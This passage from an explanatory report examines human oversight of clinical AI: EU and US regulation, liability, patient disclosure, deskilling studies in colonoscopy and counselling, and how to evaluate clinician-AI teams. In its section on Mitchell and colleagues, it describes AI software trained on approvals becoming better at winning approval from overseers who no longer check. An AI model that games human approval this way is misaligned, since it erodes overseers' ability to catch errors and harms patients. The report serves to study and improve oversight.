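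Even after August 2028, many systems will be exempt. A maker that sells the first copy of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could install a new copy in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. The exemption spares makers from redesigning products that already work, but unchanged software can still become less accurate. It also gives makers a reason to put off improvements that would count as significant changes.

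The duties may shrink too. The Commission can limit those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, so hospitals could still have to assign competent overseers to a device whose maker had been excused from part of the design duty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to a part of that list where neither article applies directly. If lawmakers did the same with medical devices, the protection would depend on what they wrote into device law.

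### The American test

American law first asks whether decision-support software is a medical device at all. Congress excluded some of it in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in non-binding guidance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January 2026 version as final. There were in fact two versions that month, and the one of 29 January, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, replaced the one of 6 January. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

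1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

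The fourth criterion makes the checkable rationale part of the law. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state which patients it is for, which data it needs, how its makers developed it and how well it did in testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient, as in the warning about Ruth's fourteen-month-old kidney test.

Software for urgent, critical decisions fails this criterion because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and that urgency increases automation bias. For example, the FDA will continue to regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but it doesn't intend to regulate comparable software that predicts longer-term risk. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)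 pointed out that the 6 January version left open when a decision counts as time-critical. A decision about Ruth's breathlessness might or might not count.

But the guidance bases this exception on how urgent the decision is, and clinicians also run out of time because of their workload. Ruth's officer has four minutes whether or not her illness is urgent. A tool can therefore pass the test because its users could review the basis of a recommendation, even if it is then used in clinics where they don't have time to do so.

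The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that offers a single answer. Such software fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. For Ruth, kidney disease is quite probable, so showing only "heart failure" shouldn't qualify. But the software would have to estimate that probability correctly to avoid giving a single answer.

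A tool that fails the test can still reach the market as a regulated device. Passing spares the maker that regulation, so the maker has a commercial reason to present its product as advice that a professional can check. The FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but the test mainly concerns what the maker intends the software to let professionals do. The physicians who were misled by cited passages were able to review the basis for the answers, and they still accepted wrong ones because the passages seemed to support them.

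### Decisions that states reserve for licensed people

Some American states prohibit AI from making specific decisions. As passed in 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients, and it requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts peer support, so it probably would not cover a service like TalkLife.

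California's Senate Bill 1120, a law on health insurers that took effect in January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

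California's approach is more useful for keeping approval from becoming a formality, because it specifies what the reviewer must consider as well as who the reviewer must be. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal, as ProPublica reported happened at Cigna, can hardly have considered the patient's history. The Illinois act requires "review" of a treatment plan, which could mean an hour's thought or a glance. But it is stricter about conversation, because it bars software from conducting therapy even with later review.

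### Blame for following and for overriding

If the officer follows the software and Ruth turns out to have a kidney disease that he would have found with a urine test, her lawyer can ask why he trusted a machine. If he overrides the software and it was right about her heart, the lawyer has a log showing that he was given the correct diagnosis and ignored it. The officer can't avoid both risks, because he doesn't know whether the software is right when he signs.

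In malpractice cases, courts generally judge whether a clinician gave the care a reasonably competent colleague would have. That standard should protect a clinician whose sensible decision turns out badly, whether or not they followed the AI's suggestion. But jurors know how the case ended, and they may judge an override differently from an ordinary mistake.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how people judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which a physician's decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly if he had accepted it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting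 the advice and giving standard care didn't soften their judgment in the same way.

If real jurors think like the participants, a physician who follows AI advice that matches normal practice has a good defence, but gets little credit for resisting unusual advice. However, the participants only read a short description of a case and didn't hear expert witnesses or discuss it with other jurors. Opinions of medical AI may also have changed since 2021.

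Fear of blame gives clinicians a reason to defer even when they have recognised the illness themselves. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 180 of the 260 cases where it and the clinician disagreed. If she can't tell which cases those are, she could be blamed for 80 wrong decisions if she always follows the AI and 180 if she never does. Deferring is safer for her and, in this example, gives more patients the right diagnosis, but 80 patients get a wrong diagnosis from a clinician who had the right one.

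Optional suggestions also put responsibility on the person who accepts them. Pham and colleagues describe the Indian copilot as a design that keeps clinical judgement and responsibility with the counsellor. This respects her role but makes her answerable for a sentence that software wrote while she was handling several other conversations. The helpline chose the copilot and decides how many clients she has at once.

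Under the AI Act, regulators can also fine organisations up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties. Dennstädt and colleagues note that these fines fall on whichever actor is responsible, such as the maker or the hospital. A fine doesn't compensate the patient or stop her from suing the clinician.

A fairer arrangement would hold each party responsible for what it controlled. The officer should answer for ignoring a urine result he had in front of him, and the clinic for giving him only four minutes. If nobody warned the clinic that the software fails in patients with old kidney tests, the maker should answer for that failure. To separate these causes, an investigator has to know what the software displayed and how long the officer had. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because patients often sue years after the event. Hospitals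 would protect their staff better by keeping the displayed suggestion, the rationale and any reason for an override with the patient's record.

### What patients are told

European law gives patients less information than it gives clinicians. Under Article 26, hospitals must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is on the Annex III list. A hospital would have to tell an emergency patient whose priority depends on AI triage, but probably not Ruth, because the list covers specific uses and doesn't include software just for being a medical device.

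Article 26 of the Act does not require hospitals to explain the AI's role to patients who ask, although Dennstädt and colleagues write that it does. Article 86 does create a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on systems listed in Annex III.

Article 50, the clearest disclosure rule, separately requires makers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI. It covers chatbots, whose users might have guessed anyway, but probably not copilots, because the client exchanges messages only with a counsellor, even when the software wrote the text sent under the counsellor's name.

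#### Clients who thought their counsellor was an AI

Shah and colleagues studied what happens when clients suspect that their counsellor is an AI. They used a language model to search 75,777 conversations on the Indian crisis line from 31 May 2024 to 31 March 2025 and found this suspicion in 1,157 (1.5%). The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

Suspicion that a counsellor was a bot often followed questions the counsellor hadn't answered directly, or replies that were repetitive, impersonal or slow. Shah and colleagues point out that counsellors may write this way because they are handling several chats or following a standard script. More than a third of the suspicions arose in the first quarter of the conversation, and some of these may have been about the helpline's automatic opening messages, which do come from a bot.

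Counsellors responded in two ways, with very different results.

| Counsellor's response | Conversations | Client became less suspicious or moved on | Other reactions, such as pressing further or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured the client | 975 | 803 (82.4%) | 172 (17.6%) |
| Steered back to the client's problem | 182 | 87 (47.8%) | 95 (52.2%) |

Answering the question seems kinder and more effective than avoiding it. The comparison can't prove this, because counsellors weren't randomly assigned to answer or avoid it. Some may have avoided the question when they were busiest, or when the client was already angry. The language model also judged the clients' reactions from text alone.

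Shah and colleagues state that no conversation involved AI assistance, though they can't rule out that a few counsellors broke the rules. But the helpline introduced its copilot on 8 March 2025, more than three weeks before their data end. Unless they excluded conversations in which counsellors used it, some of the clients who suspected AI use in March may have been partly right. The 2.6% figure is also from March, so part of the reported rise could come from the copilot rather than from growing public awareness of AI.

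The copilot also makes it harder for counsellors to honestly reassure clients that they are talking to a person. One counsellor in the study wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who has just sent an AI draft unchanged could truthfully say that she is a person, but the client may be asking who wrote the message. She might answer that she is a person, that software sometimes suggests wording, and that she can write without it if the client prefers. She might lose some of the client's trust by saying so. Shah and colleagues cite research in which people rated messages less favourably when they suspected AI, whether or not they were right, and note that transparency doesn't always build trust. But a client who later discovers a misleading denial could lose much more trust, at a time when he may need to call again.

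### What patients say they want

Among the 1,157 suspicious clients, 250 said they didn't want an AI and two said they wanted one. One of the two wrote, "Can't I talk to AI." Ten had mixed feelings, and the remaining 895, more than three-quarters, expressed no clear preference.

The ratio of 125 to 1 comes from people who had contacted a helpline staffed by humans, so it doesn't settle what patients in general prefer. People who preferred a machine could have used a chatbot instead, and those who didn't mind had no reason to raise the subject. The figures do show that a wish for a human can be strong. One client pleaded with the counsellor not to lie about whether they were human, and clients who gave a reason most often described AI as lacking empathy.

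Patients with a long-term illness also want people to oversee AI. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on online workshops with 11 people who had Parkinson's disease and, separately, with 6 health professionals. Human oversight was one of five main themes, and participants considered human review of the AI's work essential. They also discussed data security, bias, the need for explanations and the emotional effect of AI on patients.

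The workshops are better evidence of what concerns patients than of how many share each concern. The researchers recruited through personal networks and accepted only people with some understanding of AI and good English. The researchers were also designing AI tools for Parkinson's disease, and technical experts from the project joined the discussions. Above all, whether a human should review the AI's work is an easy question if review has no drawbacks. Asking whether patients would wait three more weeks for it would be more informative.

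#### Values in the suggestion

A human in charge may still not ask what the patient wants. Ruth's preferences can affect the software's suggestion only if somebody records them and the software uses them. American guidance allows this, and one of the FDA's examples is a tool that drafts a treatment plan from the patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences. But the guidance doesn't require tools to include preferences, and Europe's Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

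Advice that ignores a patient's preferences can be medically worse. Suppose one drug controls the swelling in 80% of patients who take it every day, and a gentler one does so in 70%, so the software recommends the first. Ruth, a patient whose market stall has no toilet nearby, would skip that drug on the two market days each week. If the benefit falls in proportion to the missed doses, her chance of relief is 0.8 × 5/7 ≈ 57%, so the gentler drug, which she would take every day, is better for her.

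Designers could flag an unknown patient preference as they would an old kidney test. If the screen showed "daily routine: not asked", the officer would have a reason to ask before signing.

### A human by right, or an AI by choice

Ruth can refuse the diuretic, since patients generally have the right to refuse treatment. Refusing the software is harder, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives patients that right. The EU's data-protection regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If the officer really considers the suggestion, that rule doesn't cover Ruth's case. She could still ask him to decide without the software, but if it has already sorted the queue or taken her history, she may have to start again or wait longer.

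The first argument for a right to a human clinician is that patients can hold a clinician responsible for a decision. They can also tell her things that no form asks for and expect her to take them into account. In a crisis, being heard by another person may be a large part of the help. Replacing staff with AI also raises a concern about fairness, because services short of money will be the first to do it. Their patients often have nowhere else to go, which leaves them with a poor choice between an AI and no care.

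Yet if someone writes to a helpline at three in the morning and it is full, a right to a human may only mean they have to wait. If patients may refuse an AI because the decision is theirs, the same principle supports letting them accept one. Some people may find it easier to describe something shameful to a machine. But the Illinois act bars AI therapy even for an adult who understands the offer and can't find a therapist. The state has a reason to be strict, because a desperate person is badly placed to judge whether a chatbot is safe.

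Whether an optional AI shortens the wait for a person depends on staffing. If a helpline has 100 clients an hour and enough counsellors for 60, 40 clients have to wait. If 15 clients choose an AI, only 25 still wait for a person. But if managers then cut the counsellors' capacity to 45, the service saves money while 40 of the 85 clients who want a person still have to wait, as many as before.

A helpline could respect both claims by making a human the default, stating the expected wait, and openly offering the AI to clients who want it without taking away their place in the queue. A client who mentioned saving up his tablets would go to the front. This works only where there are enough counsellors for the queue to move. Where there are none, offering the AI is defensible if independent tests have shown that it handles messages like his safely, because a bad reply could be worse for him than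 no reply.

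## What long use does to skill and attention

A patient who waits for a human clinician expects someone who can do the work without software. Optional suggestions, explained rationales and hybrid oversight depend on the same ability, because a clinician must work out at least part of the case herself to reject a wrong suggestion, find the flaw in a rationale or correct a draft. She gets less practice at this if the AI does it every day.

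Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after regular work with AI assistance. It is hard to notice while the AI works well. Suppose the clinician from the earlier example, working alone, is right in 80% of cases at first but only 70% after some years with the AI. She now accepts 98% of its right answers, up from 95%, and corrects 10% of its errors, down from 30%.

| How often she is right | Before | After some years |
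|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| With an AI that is 90% accurate | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| With an AI that is 60% accurate | 69.0% | 62.8% |

Her results with the good AI improve slightly while her own ability declines, so a hospital that measures only assisted work would miss the decline. It shows when the software breaks down, gets worse or is used on patients it handles badly.

### Three different problems

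Ruth's clinical officer might accept "heart failure" because he has forgotten how to tell heart disease from kidney disease, because he trained with the software and never learned how, or because he knows how but didn't check.

| Problem | If he works without AI and knows he is being tested | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| He has lost the skill | He does worse than he used to | Practice |
| He never acquired it | He does badly, and always did | Teaching |
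| He has stopped paying attention | He does as well as ever | Rest, fewer cases, or a reason to look |

A service that confuses boredom with a lack of skill will choose the wrong remedy, such as a refresher course for someone who is bored or a break for a beginner who needs training.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

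Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a randomised trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

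| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

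#### Why the cause is uncertain

The patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. If those people were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen with any doctor. The adjustment can't rule this out, because the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI arrived, as one would expect if there were fewer adenomas to find. (Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the software made up for only part of the loss.)

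Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests another cause in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

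Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results drift back towards the average. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, with the women accounting for about 26 of them. The women may have had more skill to lose, or their autumn results may have been unusually good.

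A comparison with similar centres that had no AI during the same months would have helped. If detection had also fallen by four points there, only two of the six points could be attributed to the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials.

Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. Osmani wonders whether the doctors had simply changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. In the other, physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both results suggest a change in attention rather than a loss of skill. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel might have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the study had none.

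It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. Per colonoscopy, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, as before (0.063 against 0.062).

### Taking the software away

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

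| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, neither group differed detectably from its starting level, with odds ratios of 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced doctors and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the more experienced. Both intervals exclude a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies measured different things.

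Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so performance may decline while doctors use AI and recover after they stop. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Both results could also be true if doctors who are used to AI mainly miss small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

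The trial also has weaknesses. The less experienced doctors did their last colonoscopies about a year and a half after their first, on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, it had little chance to deskill them.

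A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that clinicians again had plenty of time for ordinary learning over the three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concludes that using AI during training improves beginners' later colonoscopies. This is evidence against the fear that trainees who use AI never acquire the skill, but the study was retrospective and covered six endoscopists, who may have differed in other ways.

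### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, software that carries out many steps by itself, and take many of their examples from programming.

Mitchell and colleagues start from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over in a rare failure. Mitchell and colleagues add that such operators begin to judge by shortcuts, such as fluent wording or the presence of citations. Developers may then treat their approvals as a sign of quality and train the next version on them, so the software gets better at winning approval from people who no longer check. For example, if a crisis line's developers counted every draft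 sent unchanged as a good one, they would be training the copilot on the approvals of the line's most overloaded counsellors.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a fair reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show how much skill anyone loses. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence is self-reported.

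The Norwegian result doesn't refute the argument either, because a doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still practises her skills by steering the camera and examining the bowel herself. A doctor who only reviews an AI interviewer's notes no longer interviews those patients, so if oversight does erode skill, it should erode hers faster.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The first two are mostly for developers and the last three for the organisations that use the software, while monitoring involves both.

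| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own answer first, or choosing whether to see the AI's answer at all |
| Fewer and better decisions | Letting the AI act within fixed limits, and reviewing related actions together |
| Monitoring the overseer | Tracking review times and overrides, and planting known errors |
| Training | Regular work without AI, and practice in spotting typical AI errors |
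| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts |
| Role | Choosing qualified overseers who gain nothing by approving |

They don't test any of these. Other researchers have tested recording an answer first, with the mixed results described earlier, and the Swedish breast-screening trial tested a way to choose which scans get a second reader. Neither kind of trial measured whether clinicians kept their skill. Experiments have also planted errors to measure how many of them clinicians catch, but this doesn't show that planting errors keeps anyone alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes. An overseer who knows that her manager counts overrides may well override more often without checking more carefully.

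### What counsellors believe and what novices learned

Many counsellors on the Indian crisis line say the copilot has improved their skills but also worry about losing skills. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, 69.6% said the copilot had improved their skills and 7.1% disagreed. Of the 20 counsellors interviewed, 17 described gains and 11 worried about losing skills, so at least 8 mentioned both. One feared being unprepared for a later move to phone calls. A non-user avoided the copilot in order to learn the work.

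Both views could be right. A counsellor who reads good drafts may pick up better phrases while getting less practice at finding her own. Beginners were the most positive. Of those with less than six months' experience, 75% reported better skills, compared with four of the seven who had more than three years. But the study didn't test anyone's skill, and beginners are badly placed to judge their own.

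*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) measured what people wrote. In a 75-minute online session, 94 novices chatted with simulated patients. A randomly chosen half also received AI feedback on their messages during a 20-minute practice chat. The feedback named strengths and weaknesses and offered a better reply, but only after the novice had sent her own. Software then scored one chat from before the practice and one from after.

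| Change in share of messages (percentage points) | Practice only | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 (p = 0.001) |
| Good reflection of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (p = 0.32) |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (p = 0.30) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (p = 0.91) |

Louie and colleagues stress that reflections and questions improved significantly in the feedback group, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on either. The later chat was also with a different simulated patient, which alone could have changed the scores. The clear benefit of feedback is in empathy. Louie and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients resisted advice but reacted the same way whether or not novices showed empathy, so novices without feedback learned to advise less and had no reason to stay empathetic.

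The novices who practised without feedback also became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, but their empathy declined. This is a good reason not to treat the 69.6% as evidence of learning.

The trial doesn't show that the gains last or reach real clients, since the final chat came right after the practice. It had no group without AI and no group with a live copilot. The scoring software was also trained on the same collection of expert-annotated conversations as the feedback software, so it may favour the style the feedback taught.

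### Three ways to keep the skill

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the most obvious remedy, regular work without AI. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it. If the AI caused the decline, working unaided nearly half the time didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors get little feedback when they work unaided, since they usually don't find out when they overlook an adenoma.

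Unaided work also leads to more errors in patients' care. If the clinician at the start of this section, before her decline, handled one case in ten alone, she would get 8 or 9 fewer cases right per 1,000. She could avoid this by deciding those cases herself, then checking the AI's suggestions before acting on her decisions. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and the service could regularly measure her unaided ability.

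AI can also train people instead of drafting for them. Pham and colleagues recommend simulated clients and structured feedback for this purpose. Such training suits skills that a person hasn't yet acquired, and mistakes made during it don't harm anybody in distress. But the service is short of time, and one 75-minute session a month for each of 200 counsellors takes 250 hours a month in total. Training also doesn't keep counsellors attentive in the tenth chat of a shift.

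A third possibility is to withdraw help as skill grows. A new counsellor might start with whole drafts, move on to single phrases and end with safety flags only. Louie and colleagues cite research in which live suggestions sometimes left learners worse off once the AI was gone. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, who lost the software all at once, weren't detectably worse off, but they didn't clearly keep their gains either. A gradual withdrawal might work better. The service would have to test a counsellor's unaided work before each step, because her confidence could rise while her skill fell.

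A new counsellor probably needs practice with feedback before she gets a copilot, since she can't yet tell a good draft from a poor one. An experienced clinician mainly needs regular cases in which she commits to a judgment and then learns the result. Ruth's officer could diagnose his first patient each morning before opening the software, and check at the end of the month which diagnoses later tests had confirmed.

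## What evidence would show that these designs work

Ruth's officer can learn from his monthly list whether his diagnoses were right, but the district that pays for his software needs to know more. People who say such a tool works may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions improve | More right answers than clinicians give without AI | A high acceptance rate |
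| Patients do better | Fewer deaths, complications or failed treatments than in a comparable group | Better-rated notes |
| Capacity grows | More patients per hour of staff time, including review, with results no worse | Faster drafts |
| People keep real authority | Clinicians who reject wrong advice, have time to check it and suffer no penalty for refusing it | An override button, or a count of overrides |

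Approval surveys, acceptance rates and override rates can't on their own establish any of these claims. Counsellors on the Indian crisis line liked their copilot, but nobody measured whether clients were better off. As in the earlier example, the same number of overrides can occur with very different levels of accuracy, and the same is true of acceptances. Both rates become useful once a researcher knows which suggestions were right.

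### Faster, better or neither

Trials show that an AI tool can save physicians time without making their diagnoses more accurate. MedPage Today (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians who used it on rheumatology cases were about as accurate as physicians who worked as usual, but they needed less time per case. That result might please a hospital with a long waiting list but would disappoint one that wanted fewer misdiagnoses.

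In the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources, but the time per case barely differed (604 seconds against 635). In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, reviewers preferred the records of officers with AI, but treatment failures didn't differ detectably and patients were equally satisfied. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so there was no sign that officers with AI could see more patients.

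*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or health systems. The studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Most reported benefits, but these are hard to interpret because the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently.

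The evidence on language models is especially thin. In a review for Nature Medicine, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The other 3,561 used simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks.

### Why the AI should also be tested alone

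Let H be the average score of clinicians working alone, T their score with AI, and A the score of the AI alone. Then

what clinicians gain from the AI = T − H

what clinicians add to the AI = T − A.

In the earlier example, the clinician scores 88.5% with the AI, which is 8.5 percentage points higher than the clinician alone but 1.5 points lower than the AI alone. A trial that left out the AI-alone score would report only the gain.

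Two trials by Goh and colleagues made the comparison with AI alone prominent in medicine. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself, as Bokov and colleagues recount. Without the AI-alone score, readers might have concluded that GPT-4 was poor at diagnosis, rather than suspecting that physicians were using a good tool poorly. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

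In the trial of 58 physicians trained in language models, the model alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5), so training doesn't seem to have closed the gap.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. Combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). This measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Combining them brought gains where humans outperformed the AI and losses where the AI did better.

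*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents that find studies and extract their results with minimal human involvement. Its October 2026 estimate is g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The shortfall is larger, as expected if AI is now more often the stronger partner, but the two intervals overlap. Researchers should check a sample of the agents' work before relying on the new figure.

Reviews limited to medicine are more encouraging about whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone (T − H) than about whether they outperform AI alone (T − A). Across 15 studies with 498 physicians, Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy by g = 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29), which would move an average physician to about the 58th percentile of unassisted colleagues. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical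 medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. It also found better documentation with AI, but factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, which is another reason not to treat better-rated notes as better care.

Comparing a clinician-AI pair with whichever partner scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because the higher score is partly luck. Suppose clinicians and AI are each right 80% of the time, and a study measures each independently with a standard error of 4 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 82.3%, so a pair that is also right 80% of the time will appear about 2.3 points worse on average.

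Written cases also make the AI look better than it would in a clinic, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings. In Ruth's clinic the officer does that, and software working alone would have to detect the protein in her urine itself. The AI-alone score therefore doesn't predict what would happen without the officer, but it does show whether his overrides help when he and the software have the same information.

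### Counting the errors that clinicians follow

A lung pathology trial shows that counting how often pathologists follow the AI's errors can easily mislead. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 cases both with and without AI, with a four-week break in between. Half started with AI. The pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings without AI and 91.7% with it, while the AI alone was right in 97.7%.

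The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those (77.5%). To tell how often the AI misled pathologists, we also need to know what the same pathologists diagnosed without it. The table combines the published counts, with one cell calculated by subtraction.

| Pathologist's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
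| Right without AI and with it | 4,327 | 22 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 473 | 4 |
| Wrong without AI and with it | 324 | 82 |
| Total | 5,144 | 120 |

In 81 of the 93 readings that were wrong with AI, the pathologist had also been wrong without it. The other 12 went from right to wrong. The cases were hard, and pathologists working alone got only 34 of these 120 readings right.

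The 12 lost diagnoses can also mislead. They make up only 0.2% of all assisted readings, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. In the 34 readings where the AI was wrong and the pathologist otherwise had the right diagnosis, pathologists lost it 12 times (35%). If the AI were wrong in 10% of all readings and pathologists behaved the same way, they would lose about 53 right diagnoses.

Some of the 12 may have nothing to do with the AI, because people don't always read a slide the same way twice. In 20 readings, pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the AI's prediction supported it. The 120 readings also come from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists, so another 15 cases could give a very different result. The AI's agreement may also have done harm in the other 81 readings, by making a pathologist surer of a wrong diagnosis and less likely to ask a colleague.

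As the table also shows, the AI alone did better than the pathologists who used it because they corrected 26 of its errors but gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 readings where it was right. But the AI had learned partly from this hospital's slides, so it may do worse elsewhere.

### Effects that change with use

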